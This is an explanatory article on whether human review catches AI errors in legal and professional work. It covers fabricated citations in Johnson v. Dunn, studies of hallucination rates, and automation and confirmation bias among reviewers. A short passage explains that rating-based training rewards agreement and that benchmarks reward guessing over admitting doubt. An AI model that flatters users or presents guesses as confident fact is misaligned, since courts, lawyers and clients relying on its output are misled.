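# How well human review protects against errors and misuse of AI in legal and professional work

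## What human review of AI work is and why it is relied on

Human review is a person's check of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced before anyone sends, files, publishes or acts on it. For example, a lawyer might look up the cases cited in an AI-written draft, or a doctor might compare an automated summary with the patient's notes. Courts, professional bodies and AI companies rely on human review. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, read the rules, policies and training materials on AI that apply in the New York courts and found that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. But he says hardly any evidence exists on how often reviewers notice when a legal AI tool has failed.

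Professions rely on human review of AI work for understandable reasons. Williams notes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine a machine's output before relying on it. Professions that train people on the job also had routines for checking juniors' work long before chatbots existed, and rule-makers could extend those routines to software without building a new institution. Unlike a program, a human reviewer can also lose a licence or be fined.

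The amount of legal work that depends on this check has grown quickly. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of surveyed lawyers used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Among the users, 63% used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and the most common task was legal research. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of law-firm lawyers use AI at least three times a week, up from 27% in 2025. Other surveys give higher totals. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% among more than 700 lawyers, and *Scaling up*, from LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools, reports 94% among 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom. These surveys reached different people and probably counted different things as use, so the differences between their totals mean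 little, and the rise within a single survey over time is better evidence of growth.

Judges use AI tools too, though less often. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Nearly half said their court's administration had offered no AI training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower.

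### How a model produces a false citation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It does not look anything up unless its maker has connected it to a search tool. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Fabricated citations, which refer to cases, statutes or publications that do not exist, are the hallucinations that have caused the most trouble in court. By Williams's count, a public database now lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases.

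This way of writing works badly for legal citations. Their form is regular (two parties' names, a volume or database number, a court, a date), so a model trained on many thousands of them can easily reproduce it, but the link between a particular name, number and ruling follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate the difficulty with birthdays. They asked a leading open model for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

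Their explanation begins with a simpler task, that of sorting true statements from false ones. A model that cannot do the sorting will also write falsehoods, and they prove a rough lower bound:

rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the bound implies that if 20% of those in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many court decisions are probably just as rare in the training text, since few documents mention a routine order about the timing of a deposition. Later training often fails to stop models from guessing, because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that admits doubt.

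*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets this explanation of hallucination alongside two from other researchers. The first is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The second is evidence that training on human ratings rewards agreement, because raters prefer answers that agree with them, and a lawyer who asks for a case supporting a given point is in effect asking for agreement.

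### One filing, from prompt to ruling

The sanctions order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) gives examples of false citations. One filing in the case cited "Kelley v. City of Birmingham" with a database number and a March 2021 date, but the only case of that name the court could find was a 1939 decision about a traffic offence. Another citation, to "Wilson v. Jackson", had a number that belonged to a dispute over an injury at sea. The order also sets out, sometimes to the minute, how the false citations passed through a law firm and into court.

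Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, filed two motions, which are written requests to the court with legal argument. William Cranford drafted both and sent them to the two partners who supervised him. One of them, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and put the results into the drafts without looking them up. He returned one of the drafts at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The AI text was thus added at a stage that was meant to be a review. The person who prompts a model knows more than any later reviewer about which sentences came from it and what it was asked for. His name and licence are also at stake, but checking takes time immediately and a penalty may never come.

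William Lunsford, the other partner, led the practice group and had represented the prison department for more than twenty years, so a scandal threatened an important client relationship as well as his own standing. He did not read the first motion. Because Reeves had already gone through the second, Lunsford only scanned it on a Sunday evening, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. The document was clean, and nothing in it distinguished the cases ChatGPT supplied from cases a lawyer had read.

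The motions then went back to Cranford to sign. He checked the new passages for grammar and typing errors, then signed the motions electronically and filed them. He did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and he told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature on a court filing certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry. Cranford was therefore responsible for passages that a more senior lawyer had added and that he felt little need to question. The court publicly reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

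Johnson's lawyers were the first to look up the cases. They had only the finished motions and could not know who had written which parts. But they had reason to check the citations, because a false precedent might have lost their client the argument, and exposing it could only help him. This was an independent review, meaning one by someone who did not produce the work and does not share the producer's interest in having it accepted. The lawyers reported five faulty citations and suggested that AI might be responsible.

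Lawyers do not always check the other side's citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a growing number of judges who criticise lawyers for missing fake cases in an opponent's papers. One Minneapolis court complained that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fake cases. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citation only if it seemed odd or supported an unusual point.

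If the opponent misses an error, the judge's law clerk, who is also a lawyer, may catch it. Sheppard (2018), a law professor, lists verifying the citations in the parties' briefs among a clerk's general duties. A clerk can read both sides' arguments and search the same databases, and has no stake in who wins. A clerk who misses an error mostly risks the judge's displeasure. But judges' chambers now produce AI text as well as receive it. In 2025 a clerk to Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, drafted an order with the AI search tool Perplexity, and the draft reached the public record without the several levels of review that the judge said were standard. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, Wingate and a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew faulty opinions after litigants pointed out the mistakes.

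The judge is the last to review the work and has the most power to find out what happened. In Alabama, the court searched for each disputed case, found none that matched, and ordered the lawyers to explain. A judge who misses a false citation risks a reversal and some embarrassment, but the party who should have won loses more. Warning the judge does not always help. *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge copied a litigant's invented authorities into her ruling even though someone had already alerted her to the problem.

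In a growing share of cases, no supervisor or professional signer reads the complaint before it is filed. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. In the two case categories it examined closely, writing style suggested AI drafting in a net 13.9% of the later complaints not written on a standard form. The first trained reader of such a complaint may be the opponent's lawyer or a clerk.

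Other professions have comparable chains. A doctor signs an AI-drafted opinion, another doctor relies on it to treat the patient, and the patient, who has most to lose, can rarely judge it. In insurance, software may recommend refusing a claim and an employee may approve the refusal. The claimant sees a letter and perhaps a short reason. A consultant's report goes from an analyst to a partner to a client, who has often paid for it because nobody in-house could do the work. These chains usually have no equivalent of the person who caught the errors in Alabama, a trained adversary who receives the document before the decision and benefits from finding fault with it.

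### Error and misuse

An error is an unintended fault in AI output. Misuse is the use of AI for a harmful or dishonest purpose. A reader may not be able to tell from a document alone which has occurred, since either can lead to a court filing that cites the same nonexistent case.

Reeves's false citations were errors. He knew of his firm's restrictions on AI and ignored them, which makes him more blameworthy, but he did not intend to give the court invented law. He told the court that failing to verify the citations was "a serious error in judgment", and he gained nothing from their being false. A search in Westlaw, the legal database he named, would have spared him a public reprimand. Careless lawyers have reason to want their mistakes found, so they benefit from anything that makes checking quicker or harder to forget.

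A California dispute over a pet dog shows the other problem, deliberate misuse. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in a letter refusing her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, shared custody of the animal. The appeals court later fined that lawyer $5,000 for "knowingly and repeatedly" submitting fictitious citations, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*. A chatbot may well have invented the cases, but the misuse lay in continuing to cite them. Telling such a lawyer to check the citations again would not help, because a lawyer who knowingly cites fake cases can also lie about having checked them. Someone else has to catch the fakes, but Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing them and then repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court let the order stand because Torres's own side had written it.

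### What people want from review

Discussions of review often conflate three aims: catching faults, establishing who is responsible, and reassuring the public. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Butler Snow's internal review caught none of the five faulty citations. Reeves added them all while revising the drafts, Lunsford looked at only one of the two motions and did not examine its authorities, and Cranford signed both without checking what Reeves had added. But the review worked well for establishing responsibility. Within three days of the court demanding an explanation, the lawyers had said in writing who had used ChatGPT and who had signed.

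Signatures have long been used to fix responsibility for a document. The US Supreme Court has said that the federal rule on signing is meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Williams argues that a lawyer who certifies a filing accepts responsibility for whatever an AI tool produced, but does not show that relying on the tool was sensible. Judges are also expected to take responsibility for what they sign. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary to formally regulate AI use*, Senator Charles Grassley dismissed the explanation that an intern and a clerk had caused the two faulty opinions, because judges' names go on their orders.

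Holding people responsible for mistakes can improve their checking by giving them a reason to look harder, but only if they are able to look. Akber Datoo, a council member of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, compares a lawyer in a bad position to check to an electrical fuse, which does not direct the current and exists to absorb the failure. In his view, a lawyer who cannot question a system's output, or lacks the time and authority to challenge it, is not exercising professional judgment in any real sense. The comparison partly fits Cranford. He had no say in how Reeves did his research, but he had access to the same databases as Johnson's lawyers and told the court there was no excuse for not using them.

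Reassurance matters to courts because their rulings depend on public acceptance. Wingate said he took down the faulty order "to maintain the public's trust", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*, and his chambers now require independent review of every draft opinion and a printed copy of each case it cites. Butler Snow spent more on reassurance, hiring another firm, Morgan Lewis, whose team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings and found no further fabrications. Because Butler Snow paid for the review, it was not fully independent, but Morgan Lewis would have risked its own reputation by approving a fake citation. The judge cited the result as her reason for not suspending the three lawyers from practice in her district.

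A written policy reassures people with little effort. Williams observes that organisations like such policies because an auditor can inspect them, but also that they produce an "illusion of diligence". The law firm Butler Snow had required full checks of AI research by traditional methods since June 2023, nearly two years before Reeves, one of its lawyers, used ChatGPT.

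## What a reviewer must do to catch an error

Butler Snow's policy required its lawyers to check AI research, but a requirement to check does not establish how much checking is enough. That depends on how often the tool errs, how serious the errors are, how many the reviewer catches and how much the checking costs. Williams takes the first three factors from engineering risk analysis and finds that studies of legal AI have measured only how often particular tools fail at particular times.

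The share of errors that a reviewer catches is the detection rate. A rough estimate of the harm that gets past a reviewer is:

expected harm = number of items × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × harm per error

A tool that rarely errs can do more damage than one that errs often if its errors are serious or hard to spot. One overlooked precedent can lose a case, which is worse than the embarrassment of twenty misspelled words in a brief. The time checking takes limits the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer with an hour for 40 citations has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to look up a case but not to read it.

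### Commission and omission

An error of commission is a fault in the output, such as an invented case, an altered quotation or a misstated ruling. The reviewer can look up the source and compare it with the sentence that relies on it. An error of omission is something missing, such as a binding precedent the tool did not find or a fact it left out of a summary. Reading the output more carefully does not help, because a memo that misses the leading case can look exactly like a memo on a question that has no leading case. Williams concludes that the only way to find what is missing is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. He cites a New York judge, Gerald Lebovits, who considers neglect of binding appellate rulings a major problem in AI-generated filings.

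In practice a reviewer can redo part of the work. A lawyer might run a separate search on the main legal question and compare the results with the memo, and a doctor might read the original notes on a patient's medicines but not the rest of the file. Each will find omissions only in the part they redo.

Omissions are easier to measure in document review than in a brief. In document review, lawyers use software to pick out the relevant documents from a large collection. Because the collection is fixed, they can label a random sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. They can't do the same for a brief, because there is no fixed set of arguments it might have made.

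Missing a relevant case during research can also lead to a wrong citation in the draft. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave language models passages from US court opinions, each with the description of a cited ruling blanked out, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was that none applied. The six generative models tested still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those passages, depending on the model. These were inexpensive models running with little reasoning, and stronger ones may do better. But the result suggests that when a search misses the right case, a model will often cite a similar one instead.

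### Five faults in a citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted false citations from real court filings into five types of fault, all of them errors of commission. Their example of a sound citation is "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". Any part of a citation like this can be wrong: the parties' names; the volume (997), series (F.2d) and first page (762) of the published decision; the pincite (767), which is the page that supports the point; or the court and year.

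The most obvious error is a citation to a case that does not exist. For example, a plaintiff in Nevada who had no lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. The reviewer checks for this error by searching for the citation in a legal database, but an empty result does not prove that the case is invented. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not find 2,854 of them in CourtListener, a free database. Typing errors can also make a real case seem invented, as in one of those briefs, which gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276. Establishing that a case is invented usually takes longer than confirming a real one, because the reviewer has to try the parties' names or another database, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 a query.

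A citation can also attach the name of one case to the number of another. In a suit against Colgate-Palmolive, the plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. The "Wilson v. Jackson" citation in *Johnson v. Dunn* had the same fault. Because the number leads to a real case, a reviewer who looks it up will catch the error only by checking the name on the decision.

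Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a reviewer can catch invented cases and mismatched names just by looking up the citation. To catch wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings, the reviewer must check the text of the opinion.

To catch a wrong pincite, the reviewer must turn to the cited page and look for the quoted words or the point they support. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, so a reviewer without a paid subscription may be unable to check. A wrong page number seldom changes the argument, but it slows down everyone who checks the citation later.

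A reviewer can easily find an altered quotation by searching the cited opinion for the exact words. In a suit against the video game company Take-Two, the plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' power to police themselves to a Supreme Court decision, but the researchers could not find that wording in the decision. A reviewer who reads only for the sense may miss a false quotation, because it can mean the same as the real one. For example, when Liu and colleagues planted faults in old briefs to test automated checkers, they changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions".

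Misstated rulings take the longest to catch. In a Pennsylvania federal case, a lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real decision, for a rule about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint, but the opinion does not discuss that rule. A reviewer must read enough of an opinion to know what the court decided, without mistaking a party's argument or a dissent for the ruling, and then judge whether the brief describes it fairly. Experts can disagree on that judgment. When a second expert on the research team checked 40 of the misstatements in the test set, the two agreed on 95% and regarded the rest as borderline. Automated checkers also miss some of these errors. GPT-5 found every non-existent case in the test but missed about a sixth of the misstated rulings.

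Such misstatements are common in court. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters on a public tracker of AI hallucinations, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court dealt with briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A reviewer who checked only that each case existed would have missed these errors.

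An AI answer can also be wrong in a way that the five faults do not cover, by relying on the wrong version of a statute. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, examined 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that about half cite law that has since been amended or repealed. In one decision from 2014, the Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's social security payment because the statute then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. The current text lists them. An AI answer based on the current text would be wrong for that case, but a reviewer who compared it with today's statute book would find no error. The reviewer also has to find out which version was in force on the relevant date.

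### How often the tools err

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT produces non-existent cases and mismatched names. They gave eight generations of the model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check.

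These rates leave out wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated rulings, so the total share of faulty citations must be higher. But the researchers modelled their requests on filings in which courts had already found false citations, and ordinary requests may be easier. All eight models were the defaults for free users of ChatGPT, so the results are most relevant to self-represented litigants and to lawyers who use the free version.

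GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the best current models seem to invent much less. In tests on Thai law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The rate was 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and over 10% for weak models. But models probably cite statutes more accurately than cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested older models, reports that 66.9% of their references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. The Thai figures therefore probably understate how often the same models would get an American case citation wrong.

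An answer can also be wrong when all its citations are real. The leading models in the Thai tests invented almost nothing, but the best one scored 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai bar's marking scheme. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave wrong answers with high confidence to 6.7% of 60 problems in Indian contract law, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules that the legislature had since amended, and rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

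An earlier test of legal research tools showed a similar pattern. These tools search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. For their 2024 paper *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the responses. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. These rates are shares of responses, so they cannot be compared with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations.

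Looking up a cited decision may not reveal an error. In one of their examples, LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion regulations by describing a legal test that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real decision that explained the old test. No court had overturned that decision, and LexisNexis's own citation service marked it favourably. To catch the error, a reviewer had to know about the 2022 ruling or search for it.

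Both companies disputed the study, and LLRX notes that they have since released newer products, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest. The type of error it found has persisted. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that tools connected to a database tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier tools made citations up. As lawyers move to such tools, reading the cited documents becomes a larger part of the reviewer's work.

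### Forty citations

Even a small error rate adds up over a long document. Suppose that a brief has 40 citations and that each has a 6.57% chance of being false, whatever the state of the others. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.9343 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one is false is 93%. For *n* citations, an error rate *r* and a detection rate *d*, the general formula is:

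chance that at least one false citation survives = 1 − (1 − *r* × (1 − *d*))ⁿ

| Review | False citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 93% |
| One reviewer, who catches 90% | 0.26 | 23% |
| A second reviewer, who catches 90% of what the first missed | 0.03 | 2.6% |
| A second reviewer, who catches 20% of what the first missed | 0.21 | 19% |

A reviewer who catches nine false citations in ten would still let at least one through in almost a quarter of such briefs. How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one missed the error. A colleague of equal skill will probably catch it if the first reviewer was briefly distracted, but may well miss it too if the false quotation sounded right or the only database available lacked the case. A second reviewer may also look less closely, as Lunsford did in *Johnson v. Dunn*, because someone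 else has already been through the document.

In this calculation, using the better model matters more than adding a second reviewer. At the rate Claude Fable 5.2 invents citations to Thai statutes, the chance that a set of 40 contains any invented citations is under 1% before anyone checks them.

The assumption that each citation fails independently is a simplification. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that legal hallucinations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than random glitches. Some evidence suggests that they concentrate in particular subjects. In the Japanese bar exam study, the models gave the fewest references on criminal procedure, and 41.4% of those were false, the highest share of any subject. A brief on a poorly documented area of law is therefore likely to contain several false citations. The same is true of a brief whose author asked a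 chatbot to support a weak point. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, for example, all five faulty citations came from one lawyer's use of ChatGPT.

The 93% figure would be much lower if false citations were clustered in a few briefs. Suppose that about a third of the citations were false in one brief out of five, and that the other four briefs had no false citations. The average rate would be the same, but only 20% of briefs would contain a false citation, and each of those would contain about 13. Clustering makes review easier in one respect, since a reviewer who finds one fake in such a brief has good reason to check every other citation in it. But if a brief has only a few fakes, all in one section, a reviewer who checks just two or three citations could miss them.

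Different reviewers may also miss the same errors. In Demir's study, which tested models rather than people, all six text-writing models chose the same wrong ruling for one passage. Demir also tried accepting the answer of the most accurate of the six only when a model of another type agreed. This halved the wrong citations, and in the remaining half both models had picked the same wrong ruling. Two lawyers with similar training who use the same database might also make the same errors.

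### The verification-value paradox

If every output needs this much checking, AI may save lawyers less time than it seems to. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, has made this into a general argument. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A language model reproduces patterns in text and has no built-in link to the facts, so anything it writes may be false.
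2. Users cannot see how it reached an answer, so they cannot tell which parts to trust.
3. Lawyers owe duties of honesty to courts and clients, so they must verify whatever they use.
4. The net value of an AI tool is what it saves in time and money, minus the cost of verifying its output.
5. The more important the output, the more an error would cost and the more verification it needs.

He concludes that the net value will often be negligible. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, an article for the Spanish bar, adds that more complex delegated tasks take more effort to check.

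The first three premises are plausible, and the fourth is close to a definition. But the conclusion also requires that checking take about as much time as the tool saves, and none of the five premises establishes that. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* tries to show it with an example. A lawyer gives an AI tool ten hours' worth of research and gets back 25 citations, which could take eight hours or more to check. That is about 19 minutes per case, which is believable if the lawyer reads each opinion. However, a lawyer who found the 25 cases without AI would also have to read them, so much of the eight hours is not extra work caused by using AI.

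Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique written from a practitioner's point of view, objects that lawyers already verify juniors' memos and experts' reports, and that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of time. It also argues that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one, but does not measure this either. A reader replied that AI adds work that older research methods did not, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that does not exist. The reader also thought the burden lay as much in what AI leaves out as in what it includes. Both points have some force, but the first matters less as models invent fewer cases.

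The paradox is weakest for tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. Suppose a lawyer needs a case in which a court excused a late filing because the lawyer was in hospital. Finding one could take hours, but looking up a suggested case and reading a few pages takes only minutes, even if the suggestion turns out to be wrong. Checking is also quick when a tool reports that a 300-page contract has a termination clause on page 212. But if it reports that the contract has no such clause, the lawyer can confirm this only by going through the contract, so the tool saves little time.

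Errors are easiest to catch in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however unreliable the method that produced it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes doing the same for law by translating legal claims into a formal language and having software verify the arguments. This seems feasible for calculating a deadline or a tax bill. It is much harder to see how software could verify that a driver took reasonable care, because lawyers disagree about the right answer.

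Yuvaraj's argument is stronger for work in which omissions matter most. A reviewer checking that a summary of a long medical record leaves out nothing important has to read the record itself, so the summary saves the reviewer little time.

Better models do not remove the problem as long as lawyers must check everything. If each lookup takes two minutes, a reviewer will find one false citation every half hour on average at GPT-5.1's error rate. If one citation in 4,940 were false, finding each false one would take about 165 hours. Looking up all 40 citations in a brief still takes only 80 minutes, a small burden compared with a public reprimand. But a lawyer using one of the best models would probably do better to spend another hour looking for a missed precedent.

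Williams lists what a lawyer can do when full checking costs too much. The lawyer can turn down the task, do it without AI, check everything anyway, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. The lawyer can also divide the task and use AI only for parts that are easy to check. In legal research, the lawyer could let the tool suggest supporting cases, read each one before citing it, and search for contrary cases without AI.

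## Why reviewers accept wrong AI output

A reviewer with enough time and a suitable database can still let an error through. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Cranford trusted his supervisors' citations and did not look them up. People also defer to software. They may trust the machine over the evidence, stay too close to the first answer, look mainly for facts that support it, lose concentration, or stop expecting errors because errors have become rare.

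### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or without looking for such evidence. Researchers first studied it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, says that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because of human complacency. It quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, repeats a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both following a wrong instruction and overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. A lawyer may likewise cite an unsuitable case because an AI tool suggested it, or assume that no contrary precedent exists because the tool listed none.

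Wrong AI suggestions can make even experienced reviewers less accurate. The clearest estimate of this effect in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

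Doctors also follow bad advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

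The trial had no group without AI, so it could only compare bad advice with good advice. A doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion would still tend to score lower than one who was helped by a right suggestion. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and the trial cannot separate them.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which the same 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with AI, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. Each clinician read 200 scans in each condition, for a total of 8,000 pairs of readings. In 833 pairs, the clinician was wrong alone and right after seeing a correct AI diagnosis. In 132, the clinician was right alone and wrong after seeing an incorrect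 one. Automation bias made up such a large share partly because clinicians made far fewer mistakes with AI, about 290 compared with more than 1,000 without it.

### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees influences their later judgment. It resembles automation bias, but the first answer can also come from a person, such as a colleague who guesses aloud. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation.

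Reviewers normally see an answer before they work out their own. A lawyer checking a finished memo already knows its conclusion, and anyone reading a brief sees its description of a case before opening the case itself. Reviewers could answer the question independently first, but they would then lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

Confirmation bias leads people who already have an answer in mind to look for evidence that supports it and give less weight to evidence against it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from results that contradicted an AI's classification of patients into two groups. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in another it worked for neither. The physicians kept trusting the AI in both experiments, and in the second they did not notice that the treatment was useless.

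Two larger experiments included questions about law. The first, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed alone, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

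The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the chat. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting them all. On the questions the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38%) gave the right answer, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 chats, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.

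Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the chat. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. After stating an initial view, participants read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

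Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Those without the list of points were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%, so after 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The researchers suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming those tells a reviewer little about the false one. For example, a lawyer may find that a cited case exists, with the right court and date, and feel surer about an incorrect description of the ruling.

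Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because some questions may have been hard enough for a search to mislead anyone, whatever they had read beforehand. Ten more people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73% correct. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that good researchers may do better without the AI's answer, but ten people are too few to establish it.

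### Rare errors and falling attention

People tend to miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer. One reason is that the same warning sign means less when errors are rare. Liu and colleagues could not find about 10% of citations from before ChatGPT in a free legal database, although almost all of those citations were presumably real. Suppose that a reviewer uses this database, that it lacks 10% of real cases, and that an invented case never appears in it. If a share *r* of the citations is invented, then:

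chance that a citation missing from the database is invented = *r* / (*r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*))

| Share of citations that are invented | Chance that a missing one is invented |
|---|---|
| 25% | 77% |
| 6.57% | 41% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 4,940 | 0.2% |

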